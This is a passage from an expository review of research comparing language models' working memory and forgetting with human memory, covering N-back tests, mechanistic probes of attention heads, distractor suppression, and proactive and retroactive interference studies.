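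de Langis and colleagues then tested two related abilities. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which measures cognitive flexibility, the participant has to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Healthy adults sort about 77% of cards correctly. With instructions like those given to people, the six models managed 12–32%, and choosing one of the three rules at random would give about 33%. Advice on strategy raised the best score to 52%. Accuracy also declined over the course of the session in all six models, much as it did in Hu and Lewis's drifting models.

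The flanker test measures attentional control. The participant responds to the middle letter of a row such as BBCBB and ignores the letters around it. When the surrounding letters called for a different response, the models were right 40–60% of the time, compared with 93–96% for people. Written reasoning largely fixed this. Llama 3.1 8B scored 47% on these rows and a version trained to reason scored 91%, although the same training did not help it sort cards.

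### Does working memory track general ability?

In people, working memory scores correlate strongly with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. According to Burgoyne and Engle (2020), this correlation led some researchers to suggest that the two might be a single ability. If N-back measures something similar in language models, models with higher scores should also do better on other hard tasks.

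Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, found a link between models' working memory capacity and their results on standard benchmarks. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports another. Its 15 frontier models were nearly perfect at repeating digits forwards but did very badly at reversing them, and their backward scores correlated with their scores on two sets of abstract visual puzzles, Raven's Progressive Matrices and ARC-AGI-1. De Langis and colleagues, by contrast, found no human-like correlation between models' working memory and their results on tests of flexibility and attention.

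These findings do not conflict, because the studies correlated memory with different abilities. Standard benchmarks draw heavily on knowledge and problem-solving, whereas card sorting requires the model to drop a rule that has stopped working. The six-model study also had little chance of detecting a correlation, because with so few models a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. Five of the six scored between 30% and 32% on card sorting with the basic instructions, so there was almost no variation for memory to predict.

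The positive correlations are also weaker evidence for the analogy than they seem. Larger and better-trained models tend to do better on nearly everything, including following instructions, so we would expect N-back and benchmark scores to rise together even if neither depended on working memory. In de Langis and colleagues' data, the number of parameters correlated at 0.82 with average span performance. Comparing models of the same size and amount of training would be more informative. An even better test would be to improve one model's N-back performance by changing its internal computation, then see whether its benchmark scores also rise.

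### What N-back measures in people

Psychologists have had similar doubts about the N-back task's construct validity, meaning how well it measures the ability it is said to measure. Kane, Conway and colleagues (2007), in *Working Memory, Attention Control, and the N-Back Task*, gave people 2-back and 3-back tasks along with the operation span test and a test of fluid intelligence. If N-back and operation span both measured working memory capacity, people who did well on one should have done well on the other. But the two scores correlated only weakly, and each predicted a separate part of the variation in fluid intelligence.

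Kane and colleagues also placed lures one position back, and people mistakenly reported matches for them more often than for other non-matching letters. A familiar letter can tempt someone to report a match even if they remember the sequence well. The human curve therefore reflects resistance to this temptation as well as the storage and updating that Cowan identified. Finding the same curve in a model would not show which of these processes the model shares with people.

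N-back and span scores also rank models differently. Among the six models in de Langis and colleagues' results, Qwen2 7B had the highest accuracy on both 2-back and 3-back but the lowest on reading span, and it never correctly reversed 15 digits. Across the six, average 3-back accuracy and backward span are essentially uncorrelated. Six models are too few to settle whether an N-back score is a general measure of a model's working memory, but these results don't support treating it as one.

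A falling curve shows that a model gets worse at the task, as presented, when N increases. To call this a limit on the task itself, researchers must show that the model's answers follow the instructed N and that the decline persists with good examples. Llama 3.1 70B and most of Gong's models meet both conditions. Even then, N-back does not test whether a model can hold information absent from its input. *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (2025) tested that ability directly in 17 models, including some trained to reason, and they consistently failed.

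## What goes wrong inside a model when it fails the N-back task?

Language models usually report a match on lures, which are letters that appeared recently but not N places back. In the 2-back task, the last letter of F, B, D, F is a lure because it matches the letter three places back, not two. Gong tested all 15 models at 2-back with lures that matched a letter one place away from the correct position. The median model reported a match on 79% of these lures but only 4% of other non-matching letters. Guessing would have produced both errors about equally often, so it does not explain these results.

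A model that fails the N-back task might attend to the wrong letter, or it might attend to the right one but have the other letters interfere with its answer. We can't distinguish these failures from error rates, because both end in the same wrong answer, and psychologists find them hard to separate in people for the same reason. In a transformer, we can measure where attention goes on each trial and what later layers do with the result.

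### Two explanations of the same errors

According to the precision account, attention cannot concentrate on the letter N places back, so the model retrieves neighbouring letters instead. *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (Gong and Zhang, 2024) proposed this explanation, based on executive attention theory, which attributes the limits of human working memory to scarce attention rather than storage.

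Gong and Zhang trained very small transformers on the N-back task, mainly with one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward network. They trained 50 models for each N. During training, attention became concentrated on the letter N places back, and answers were more accurate at positions where that letter received more attention. Accuracy fell as N grew from 1 to 6.

They measured the spread of attention by its entropy,

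$$H=-\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\ln a_{ij}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and the sum covers every position in a sequence of 24 letters together with each position it can attend to. If one position gives weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to three letters, it adds 0.39 to the total. With equal weights it adds 1.10. The total rose with N while accuracy fell, and Gong and Zhang suggested that the spread of attention causes the limit.

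This evidence is only correlational, and a harder task could make a model both less focused and less accurate. Most of the models with a second layer or extra heads scored above 95% at every N. Gong and Zhang warned against direct comparisons with pretrained language models, which learn from large amounts of ordinary text and are far more complex.

The interference account holds that attention finds the right letter but the content of other letters corrupts the decision. Xiong and colleagues argue for this in a 2026 paper that also appears under the title *In-context superposition*. They found that a two-layer transformer can learn to solve such tasks perfectly, while pretrained models still do worse under higher load and are biased towards recent items. According to their analysis, pretrained models hold several letters in overlapping patterns of activation and must suppress the irrelevant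 ones to recover the target, rather than simply copying it. Performance improved when they suppressed information about the letters' identity.

That improvement shows that the content of the letters hurts performance somewhat, but it doesn't show where attention was on the trials the models got wrong. Dongyu Gong, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, examined those trials in October 2026, testing his earlier explanation against its rival. The two explanations lead to opposite predictions about what happens inside the model.

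| Measurement | Precision account | Interference account |
|---|---|---|
| Attention when the model misses a match | On a neighbouring letter | On the target |
| Activations when the model falls for a lure | Do not show that the repeat is at the wrong distance | Show it, but the decision ignores it |
| Change that should help most | Sharper attention | Less content from other letters |

### Where models look when they miss a match

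Gong first had to find the attention heads that the model uses to perform the task. He ranked them by activation patching, using pairs of prompts that differed only in the target letter. At 2-back, removing the ten highest-ranked heads lowered $d'$ by a median of 1.36, while removing ten random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.04.

For each missed match, Gong then checked whether the top five heads, on average, attended to the target. When they did, he used a classifier trained on trials the model got right to test whether the heads' combined output still indicated a match. The table gives medians across the 15 models, so the columns do not sum exactly to 100%.

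| What happened on missed matches | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|
| Attention was not on the target | 16% | 7% |
| Attention was on the target, but the heads' output was already wrong | 40% | 54% |
| The heads' output was right, but later layers lost the answer | 42% | 38% |

The first row accounts for few of the misses, and its share is smaller at 3-back. If poor aim caused the misses, that row should account for most of them, and its share should probably grow with N.

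Two models are exceptions. Attention was off the target in 72% of GPT-2 large's misses at 2-back and 54% at 3-back. For Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model tested, the figures were 68% and 51%. Removing ten of Qwen2.5-14B's top heads lowered $d'$ at 2-back only from 2.42 to 1.94, so other heads may find the target when the top heads do not. This explanation fits GPT-2 large less well, because the same removal cut its $d'$ roughly in half. The precision account could still explain many of GPT-2 large's misses.

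An attention head can also focus on the target imprecisely. If it gives the target 60% of its attention weight, the other 40% goes to other tokens, whose content is mixed into the head's output. To find out whether this dilution matters, we have to sharpen the attention and see whether the model's answers improve.

### Information that a model has but does not use

The second prediction concerns lures. Gong trained a linear probe to tell from a model's activations whether a repeated letter was at the target position or a lure position. He compared the probe with the model's own preference for "match" over "no match". He scored both by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen match ranks above a randomly chosen lure. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

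At 2-back, the probe's AUC was between 0.97 and 1.00 in every model, while the median AUC for the models' own preferences was 0.63. At 3-back, the median was 0.98 for the probe and 0.58 for the preferences. At 2-back, the probe also correctly classified a median of 95% of the lures that a model had mistaken for matches, and all of them in Pythia-2.8B.

The models' activations therefore contained the information needed to reject the lures, but a probe can recover information that a model does not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes recovered a linguistic property, such as the tense of a verb, about equally well from models trained on tasks that required it and models trained on tasks that did not.

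A probe can also succeed by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check for this, in which researchers give words random labels and see whether the probe learns those too. It also describes earlier work by Elazar and colleagues, who removed the direction a probe had found and measured how much the model's performance changed.

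In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a finer version of this test to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer factual questions falsely and used a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They then split the model's activations into thousands of features and removed 16 at a time. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered mainly to the probe and 1% for random features. The probe was connected to the behaviour, but many of the features it relied on most had little effect on the answers.

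A model can also use information that a probe can hardly read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, the vectors at the objects' positions influenced the model's count even though a probe could hardly read the count from them. In the last layer, a probe could read the count accurately from those vectors, but they no longer influenced the model's answer. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks or ignores a piece of information.

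In the N-back task the gap between probe and model is itself the finding. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, give a precise way to describe such a gap. They define a model's routing efficiency as

$$\eta=\frac{I(V;Y)}{I(V;H)}$$

where $V$ is the correct value, $H$ is the model's internal state and $Y$ is its answer. $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The answer depends on the internal state, so it cannot reveal more about the correct value than that state does, and $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. If a probe's output reveals more about the correct value than the model's own answer does, the model must be leaving some information unused.

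Karim and colleagues found a large gap of this kind on a different task. A prompt assigned one word to KEY1 and, after some filler, another to KEY2. After more filler, it asked for KEY1. When Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong word, a probe on the last layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) had earlier reported that models' activations encode where the crucial information is in a long text even when their answers fail to use it, a pattern the paper called "know but don't tell".

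With 1,024 tokens of filler between the parts of the prompt, repeating the correct assignment near the question raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. The repetition is a practical remedy, but it doesn't show that the model originally failed at using the information, because it also provides a fresh copy that is easier to find. A test of the interference account has to keep the target unchanged and vary something else.

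### Sharper attention or less interference

To sharpen attention, Gong multiplied a head's scores before the softmax, which shifts weight toward the positions with the highest scores. To reduce interference, he weakened the information about which letter was on each line of the prompt except the target's. He calls these non-target letters distractors.

To find the information that distinguishes the letters, Gong averaged a model's activations for each of the 20 letters. The differences between these averages span 19 directions in the residual stream. At the input and after every layer, he removed half of each distractor's component along those directions.

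Sharpening raised $d'$ by a median of 0.05 across the models at 2-back, 3-back and 4-back, while suppressing half of the distractor content raised it by 0.60. Suppression helped in 42 of the 43 combinations of model and N, excluding two in which the model started at chance. The largest gain was in Qwen2.5-14B at 3-back, where $d'$ rose from 1.60 to 3.38.

Gong also varied the sharpness of every head at once, trying seven settings at 2-back and 3-back. The best setting was slightly flatter than normal in 20 of 30 cases and sharper than normal in only two. Focus matters to the three most important heads, since flattening them lowered $d'$ by a median of 0.32, but they were evidently focused enough already.

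To check whether removing any 19 directions would help, Gong repeated the procedure with 19 random directions, and $d'$ changed by a median of −0.03. In another control, he removed the target's letter identity instead of the distractors', and $d'$ fell by a median of 1.54. The models were therefore relying on the target's content, as the interference account requires.

A simple equation shows why suppression can help so much more than sharpening. Gong treats the model's decision as a sum of evidence from the target, evidence from the distractors and other noise. After removing a fraction $\alpha$ of the distractor content, which leaves a fraction $r=1-\alpha$, sensitivity is

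$$d'(\alpha)=\frac{T+r\beta}{\sqrt{r^2\sigma_D^2+\sigma_z^2}}$$

The numerator is the average difference in evidence between match and non-match trials. Its first term, $T$, comes from the target. It grows with the strength of the signal for a match, and with how closely that signal lines up with the direction in the activations that the decision depends on. The second term, $\beta$, is the distractors' contribution to this difference. Gong assumes it is zero or negative, meaning that distractors push towards "match" at least as strongly on non-match trials as on match trials. This is plausible because lures occur on non-match trials. In the denominator, $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance that distractors add from trial to trial, and $\sigma_z^2$ is the variance from everything else.

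Suppose the target's term is 3, $\beta$ is −0.5, $\sigma_D$ is 1.5 and $\sigma_z$ is 1. These numbers are invented. With nothing removed,

$$d'(0)=\frac{3-0.5}{\sqrt{2.25+1}}=1.39$$

Removing half of the distractor content gives

$$d'(0.5)=\frac{3-0.25}{\sqrt{0.5625+1}}=2.20$$

Removing all of it gives 3. The change helps by reducing the push in the wrong direction and making the evidence less variable.

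Sharpening one head does much less if that head already gives the target 95% of its weight, because the distractors share only the other 5%. Their content can still reach the decision through other heads and through what earlier layers have added to the residual stream. The equation also explains the random control. In a model whose vectors have 1,024 numbers, 19 random directions contain on average only 1.9% of a vector's squared length, so removing them leaves nearly all the distractor content in place.

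As the equation predicts, suppression reduced false alarms and barely changed hits. The median false-alarm rate fell from 23% to 9%, while the hit rate went from 81% to 83%. Misses were almost as common as before, so the result is better evidence about why models report false matches than about why they miss real ones.

Suppression is also an imperfect test, despite the +0.60 gain. Gong had to know which line held the target in order to spare it, so the procedure gives the model a hint about where to look. Suppression also changes attention. The model computes its keys from the residual stream, so weakening the F in a lure makes the lure a poorer match for the current F and less likely to attract attention. Suppression might therefore help even a model that fails because it attends to the wrong lines. The evidence against the precision account is strongest when the gain is combined with the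 separate finding that attention is usually on the target when a model misses a match.

### When attention does go to the lure

On lure false alarms, unlike on most misses, the model attends to the wrong letter. Attending to a lure is not necessarily a mistake, even though it looks like the error the precision account describes. A person with the letters printed on a sheet might notice the earlier F, count three places back and correctly answer "no match". An attention head responds to the letter as well as its position, so we should expect a repeated F to attract attention even at the wrong distance.

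The model mistakenly treats that F as if it were two places back. On the precision account, this happens because attention no longer distinguishes between the two distances. But Gong's probe shows that the activations still contain the information needed to tell them apart, even on lure trials where the model wrongly reports a match.

The failure of sharpening is weaker evidence against the precision account for lures than for misses. Suppose a head gives the target a score of 1 and the lure a score of 2, so that the lure gets 73% of the weight. Sharpening by doubling both scores raises the lure's share to 88%. Sharpening can correct attention that is spread too widely, but when attention is mostly on the wrong letter, it gives that letter even more weight. The case against the precision account for lures therefore depends mainly on the probe. At 3-back, the probe was less accurate in the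 four GPT-2 models, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.89, so their last layers had lost some of the information about distance.

### What one attention layer cannot do

Gong and Zhang did see a decline in one-layer models. Gong later looked for the cause by training 300 such models, 50 for each N from 1 to 6. Their average $d'$ fell from 2.67 at 1-back to 2.15 at 6-back.

A one-layer model has trouble comparing two letters. Suppose there are only two letters, A and B, and attention always takes a fixed mixture of the current letter and the target. A linear readout of that mixture scores each pair by adding a number for the current letter to a number for the target. The scores for the two matches, AA and BB, have the same total as the scores for the two non-matches, AB and BA, because both totals contain the same four numbers. So no threshold can have both matches above it and both non-matches below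 it.

The only way for such a model to detect a match is to change where it attends. Its attention score for an earlier letter has two parts, one that depends on the two letters and one that depends on the distance between them:

$$s_{ij}=c(x_i,x_j)+p(i-j)$$

When the current letter matches the target, the letter N steps back, the content part $c$ changes the target's share of attention, and the model can use that change to detect the match. Gong confirmed this by editing the attention of 720 trained one-layer models, the original 300 and 420 variants. When he replaced each model's attention with a fixed mixture of the current letter and the target, $d'$ stayed within 0.07 of zero, even though the attention was in exactly the right place. Among the original 300, $d'$ was higher in models whose attention to the target differed more between matches and non-matches (a rank correlation of 0.62).

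The models used this signal in different ways. At 1-back, every model attended more to the target when it matched. At 6-back, only 18% did, and the rest attended less to the target when it matched.

The precision account makes more specific predictions about these small models. If each of $K$ other positions has a score at least $\Delta$ below the target's, softmax gives the target a weight of at least

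$$\frac{1}{1+Ke^{-\Delta}}$$

If the correct position's attention score is 4.5 higher than the score of each of 23 other positions, softmax gives it a weight of 0.80. A gap of 6 raises the weight to 0.95. A lure has the same letter as a matching target, so their scores differ only in the distance part, $p$. If distance N has an advantage of $\delta$ over the neighbouring distances, a lure at one of those distances gets $e^{-\delta}$ times the weight that the same letter would get at distance N. With an advantage of 3.6, the lure gets 2.7% of that weight.

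If imprecise attention caused the decline, $\delta$ should shrink as N grows, and models with a larger $\delta$ should make fewer lure errors. Neither prediction held. The average $\delta$ was 4.5 at 1-back, rose to 6.7 at 5-back and dropped to 3.6 at 6-back. Across the 300 models, $\delta$ had almost no correlation with lure errors (−0.03) or with $d'$ (−0.05). Gong notes that the lure-error prediction is weaker when a matching letter already takes most of the attention, so that result alone is not decisive. But sharpening the trained attention also made performance worse from 1-back to 5-back. At 1-back it lowered $d'$ from 2.70 to 2.20, because these models use the weight on other letters to compute their answers.

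One prediction of the precision account was correct. Replacing softmax with a rule that does not force the attention weights to sum to one improved performance and made it decline less steeply as N increased. A rule that keeps only the highest scores had the same effects, but a version of softmax designed to stop attention from spreading out over long texts did not help. Competition for a fixed total of attention does seem to limit one-layer models, but their performance declines with N because of how their attention responds to matching letters, not because the target becomes harder to locate.

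A second layer removes the problem. The first layer copies the letter from N places back into the current position, whatever letter it is. This puts both letters in the same vector, where the second layer can compare them without competition from the rest of the sequence. In Gong's two-layer models the decline disappeared, and $d'$ was between 4.5 and 7.2 at every N with three common ways of encoding position. A single model trained on all six values of N reached a $d'$ of 7.7 to 7.8. Two-layer models failed at every N when they had no position code, or one that only gives more weight to recent letters, because they could not pick out the letter exactly N places back.

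The pretrained models in Gong's study have between 6 and 48 layers, enough for the two-step method, but they still get worse as N grows. Xiong and colleagues had found the same contrast. The limit therefore depends on what the model learned, not on the transformer architecture. These models learned mostly from ordinary text, which rarely requires comparing each letter with the one three places earlier.

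Recurrent networks have a real storage limit because they carry everything they remember in a state of fixed size. Gong trained one common type, the LSTM, on the same task. With a state of 512 numbers it solved the task at every N, but with 32 numbers its $d'$ fell from 8.2 to 1.8. The selective state-space model, a newer type of network, declined from 8.2 to 2.9 even with 512 numbers. Like attention, it weights its input according to content, so the decline is not unique to softmax.

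### How far the findings reach

Gong studied one family of tasks, with random letters, in an unusual setting where the models always saw the correct answers to earlier letters. The newest models he tested date from 2024. The top heads matter less in the larger models, so the analysis of individual heads may not carry over to models with more than 14 billion parameters. Suppressing distractors still helped at 14 billion parameters, and it generally helped larger models more. The equation for $d'$ is a simplified description of the decision, and Gong did not derive it from any model's trained weights.

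The paper on backward digit span provides some indirect support. It suggests that frontier models' failures at reversing digits may come from interference while they manipulate the list, since they can repeat the same digits forwards almost perfectly. But these results are behavioural, and a model could also fail at reversal because it loses track of position. Telling these explanations apart requires measurements like Gong's, which need access to a model's activations.

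Gong and Xiong and colleagues both compare the models' failure to interference theories of human working memory, in which several items remain available but compete when a person tries to use one. This is a closer similarity than the shared drop in scores as N rises, because it concerns the cause of the errors. However, the cause is less certain in humans. Beukers, Hamin and colleagues argue in *When Working Memory May Be Just Working, Not Memory* that people may do the N-back task using episodic memory, the memory for particular events, instead of a small working-memory store. They propose that this could explain both the effect of N and the errors on lures.

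If they are right, people doing the task may also retain far more letters than they can use reliably, and the difference in access between people and transformers would be smaller than it first appears. But no experiment on people has yet separated finding a letter from using it on each trial, as Gong did in models.

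## Do language models forget in the same way as people?

Gong compared models' N-back errors to interference theories of human memory, which psychologists developed to explain forgetting in general. If models resemble people in this respect, they should also make the errors these theories predict on other memory tasks.

Suppose a nurse records a patient's blood pressure as 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. Someone who learns the readings in order and then gives 128 as the latest shows proactive interference, in which old material disrupts recall of new material. If they instead give 125 as the first reading, they show retroactive interference, in which new material disrupts recall of old. Psychologists often measure both by teaching a person two responses to the same cue, one after the other, and then asking for one of them.

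### Losing track of the latest value

In *Unable to Forget*, Chupei Wang and Jiaqiu Vince Sun gave models long streams of such updates. Each of 46 categories, such as "visual art" or "landform", received between 3 and 400 values, interleaved with those of the other categories. The model then had to give the latest value in every category. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates:

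$$A(n)\approx a-b\log_{10}n$$

Here $n$ is the number of updates per category, and $a$ and $b$ differ between models. A model loses the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in $n$, so one that loses 40 between 4 and 40 updates should lose another 40 between 40 and 400. Larger models declined more slowly, but a longer context window made no significant difference.

More updates also make the input longer. To separate the effect of updates from that of length, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same and varied how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly always right with two categories, but right less than 5% of the time with 46. Input length can't explain that drop, and proactive interference alone can't either, since each category had just as many old values in both cases. The model also had to give more answers when asked about 46 categories.

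Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) controlled more cleanly for prompt length in *When Context Changes*. They asked for one current value in prompts that also contained either 256 old values or neutral text of similar length. With the old values present, GPT-4o returned one of them on 32 of 36 prompts, even when it could reason briefly first. With the neutral text, it answered all 36 correctly.

In Wang and Sun's task, telling a model to forget the earlier updates to a category raised accuracy by less than ten points at 100 updates, and the remaining errors clustered around the instruction. Inserting a fake exchange partway through the stream worked better. In it, a user asked for the current values, an assistant answered, and the user started what looked like a new task. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it otherwise did at 30–45. In earlier experiments that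 Wang and Sun cite, people could set old material aside when told to, and their recall levelled off as old associations accumulated.

People with a larger working memory capacity tend to resist proactive interference better, so Wang and Sun treat a model's resistance as a measure of its working memory. They argue that the number of updates, the number of categories and the length of each value all use up a single limited capacity, because accuracy fell in a similar way when any of the three increased.

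Similar curves are weak evidence for a shared capacity. When Wang and Sun made each value ten words long, every model's accuracy fell below 40%, and at forty words nearly all were below 5%. But a longer answer also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that got each word right 91% of the time, independently of the others, would reproduce ten words correctly 39% of the time and forty words 2% of the time.

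The decline is also less widespread than in May 2025, when Wang and Sun finished their experiments. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reason before answering, correctly answered all 36 of Guo and colleagues' prompts with 256 old values. But GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered only 9 of 40 questions about more complex warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations. It answered all 40 correctly when given the final state. Those questions require working through a long chain of dependent changes, so interference may not have caused the failures.

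### First values survive better than latest ones

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) used similar streams to measure both kinds of interference. They asked each model two questions about the same sequences, one about the first value in each category and one about the latest. Thirty-nine models completed every level from 3 to 300 values per category.

| | First value (retroactive interference) | Latest value (proactive interference) |
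|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with 3 values per category | 94% | 94% |
| Accuracy with 300 values per category | 25% | 3% |
| Variation between models that size explains | 49% | 6%, not significant |
| Errors with no value returned | 51% | 43% |
| Errors with another value from the same category | 46% | 56% |

Chattaraj and Raj gave each model two scores, one for each question, summarising its accuracy across all levels. The maximum score was about 188. All 39 models scored higher on the question about first values, by an average of 69.5 points. Proactive interference therefore reduced accuracy more than retroactive interference did in every model.

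People usually show the opposite order when tested immediately on paired associates, but the order depends on the experiment. Chattaraj and Raj note that proactive interference can be stronger after extended learning of the earlier material or a change of category. They did not test people, and their hardest test is too long for people, who would need about 19 hours to read its 13,800 pairs at five seconds each. With three values per category, the level closest to a practical human experiment, the models did equally well on the two questions on average. The reversal therefore depends largely on loads with no matching human data.

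The size of the gap also varied widely. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178 for first values and 170 for latest ones, while o1 scored 186 and 22. All seven Claude models had gaps below 40 points. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that transformers favour early tokens because every later token can attend to them. But all the models they tested are transformers, so this can't by itself explain why some show almost no gap. Differences in training are a plausible reason.

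### What does the reversal refute?

These results count against the claim that models forget as people do, if that means they show the usual human order on paired associates. They don't count against the narrower claim that similar items compete at retrieval, because competition could favor either the older or the newer item. Both kinds of error in the table include many values from the right category but the wrong position, as we would expect if similar items compete.

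The results cast more doubt on the idea that a single capacity determines resistance to both kinds of interference. If it did, models that did well on first values should also have done well on latest ones, but the two scores correlated at only 0.21 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.49).

However, noise can make the measured correlation weaker than the true one. Suppose 80% of the variation in one score and 50% of the variation in the other reflects real differences between models, and the rest is noise. A perfect correlation would then be measured as √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63, which is outside the interval, while a true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as 0.38, which is well inside it. Unless the scores are very noisy, the data are therefore hard to reconcile with a single capacity that fully determines both scores, but they are compatible with one that partly determines both.

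A defender of the human comparison could also blame the mismatch on the assumption that an item's position in the prompt corresponds to when a person learned it. People learn the second response after the first, which may already have faded, while a transformer still has both in its prompt when it answers. Without this assumption, the human order gives no prediction about models, so the reversed order doesn't count against the analogy, and a matching order wouldn't have supported it.

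Wang and Sun assume that resistance to proactive interference measures working memory. That assumption needs a different test. Researchers could check whether resistance predicts scores on N-back or backward digit span tasks among models of similar size and training.

### Do two scores mean two mechanisms?

Chattaraj and Raj propose that retroactive and proactive interference depend on separate processes. In their account, retroactive interference depends on whether the model retains the first value after later ones appear. They compare this retention to consolidation, the gradual stabilising of a human memory. Proactive interference depends on whether attention can select the latest value over older ones.

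The first half of this account fits transformers badly. In people, new learning can disrupt a memory that has not yet stabilised. In a transformer, the first value may become harder to retrieve, but nothing overwrites its record, because the cached keys and values of earlier positions never change.

A single retrieval process could also produce two different scores. Suppose the model chooses among the values by softmax, and the correct value's logit is higher than each of $K$ others by $\Delta$. The correct value's probability is then $1/(1+Ke^{-\Delta})$, the same formula as for attention to the target in the N-back task.

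If the first value is easier to pick out than the latest, $\Delta$ is larger when the question asks for the first value. With 300 values, $\Delta=4.6$ gives 25% for the first value and $\Delta=2.2$ gives 3% for the latest, matching the averages in the table. The formula is too simple to fit the whole curve, since it gives 67% for first values at 50 per category, where the models averaged 96%. But it shows that one process can produce very different scores on the two questions. If the two values of $\Delta$ varied independently between models, the scores would be uncorrelated even though every model used the same process.

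The evidence from model size is weak because developers have not published the sizes of many of these models. Chattaraj and Raj's estimates give GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano the same 2.5 trillion parameters, although nano is the smallest version in the family. Wang and Sun limited their analysis of size to open models and found that larger ones resisted proactive interference better. Among the 13 open models in Chattaraj and Raj's data, the rank correlation between size and score is about 0.75 for first values and 0.37 for latest ones. This difference is in the same direction as in the full set of models, but 13 models are too few to establish it.

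The error types are also less distinct than the two-process account suggests. Chattaraj and Raj describe failures on first values as passive and failures on latest values as active intrusions, but both kinds of question produced many errors of each type.

Chattaraj and Raj's most interesting evidence is that, with 200 or more values, a session's accuracy on latest values tended to be either above 85% or below 5%. They attribute this to attention committing to either early or recent items, though they acknowledge that behaviour alone cannot rule out a single mechanism. If the 46 categories competed separately, we would expect more sessions in between. Something must affect most of the answers at once, but a model that misread the question for a whole session would produce the same split. Scoring the model's wrong answers against the first-value question, as Hu and Lewis did with other values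 of N, would help separate these explanations.

### Do errors come from early or recent items?

Xiong and colleagues found that models' errors on the N-back task were biased towards recent letters. If models were generally biased towards recent items, they should recall the latest value more easily than the first, but Chattaraj and Raj found the reverse in every model. A model's bias must therefore depend on the task.

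Studies disagree about which old value a language model gives when it fails to recall the latest one. Chattaraj and Raj found that with three values per category, the wrong answers were mostly values from near the start. With more values, the average position of the wrong answers moved to the middle, as it would if the model chose at random among the old values. Wang and Sun found almost the opposite progression. With few updates, the wrong answers were values from just before the correct one, and with many they spread out, with a substantial share from the earliest updates.

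Guo and colleagues found a clear bias toward recent values when they asked about a single variable. When the variable had four old values, Qwen2.5-7B gave the most recent of them in 92 of 113 errors, compared with about 28 expected by chance, and never gave the first. Redirecting attention toward the current value corrected most such errors in several models. N-back errors, however, mainly reflect interference from other letters after the model has attended to the right one, so models may fail at different steps in the two tasks.

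An early study, *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023), reported that GPT-J, like people, remembered the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. In *Lost in the Middle* (2025), Salvatore, Wang and Zhang showed how training can produce a preference for either end. They trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. Models that learned to recall the whole list in any order tended to start with its first items, while those that learned to recall only the last few items favoured recent ones. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks recalled the beginning and end of the list best.

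They then disrupted attention sinks, which are initial tokens that receive a lot of attention despite carrying little information. The preference for early items disappeared, but recall of the last few items did not change. If attention sinks also cause the early intrusions in larger models, disrupting the sinks should reduce errors from the first few values without affecting errors from recent ones. These studies of updating did not include that test.

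### Recognising a familiar combination

Recall requires a person to produce an item, whereas recognition only requires them to judge whether they have seen it before. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) compares models with people on recognition, including the fan effect, in which the more facts a person learns about something, the harder it is to recognise any one of them.

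Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a list that paired made-up objects with locations. Each object and location appeared in 1 to 20 pairs. The model then had to say whether each test pair had been on the list. Half of the test pairs were new combinations of objects and locations from the list.

As the number of pairs per item rose from 1 to 20, the model continued to recognise studied pairs almost perfectly, with hit rates of 97% and 99%. But its false alarms, in which it accepted new combinations as studied, rose from 17% to 53%. False alarms also rose in two human experiments. In one, they went from 9% to 22% as the number of facts rose from one to four, with no consistent fall in hits. In the other, hits fell as well.

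This experiment is a better test of the analogy than a simple comparison of scores because two theories of human memory predict different results. In ACT-R, a computational theory of cognition, the associations of a cue share a limited strength. The strength of each is

$$S_{ji}=S-\ln(\text{fan}_j)$$

where $S$ is the maximum strength and $\text{fan}_j$ is the number of facts associated with cue $j$. Going from 1 fact to 20 subtracts about 3 from each association, so the evidence for studied pairs should weaken. Global-matching theories instead add up how closely a test item resembles everything on the list. A new pair made from two frequently studied parts should then seem familiar.

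Cao and colleagues measured the evidence as the logarithm of the odds the model gave to "old" over "new", so 0 means it favoured neither answer. For new combinations, the average rose from −4.7 for items with few associations to about 0 for items with many. For studied pairs it rose from 6.6 to 8.3, whereas ACT-R predicts a fall. The result favours global matching. A general drift toward answering "old" can't explain these increases, because the test presented items with few and many associations in random order. But Cao and colleagues have not yet fitted either theory to the individual answers.

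Some of the other similarities that Cao and colleagues list are weaker. The model's recognition gets worse on longer lists, which they count as human-like because people's recall also gets worse. But they also point out that list length has little or no effect on people's recognition in well-controlled experiments, so the model differs from people when both are tested on recognition.

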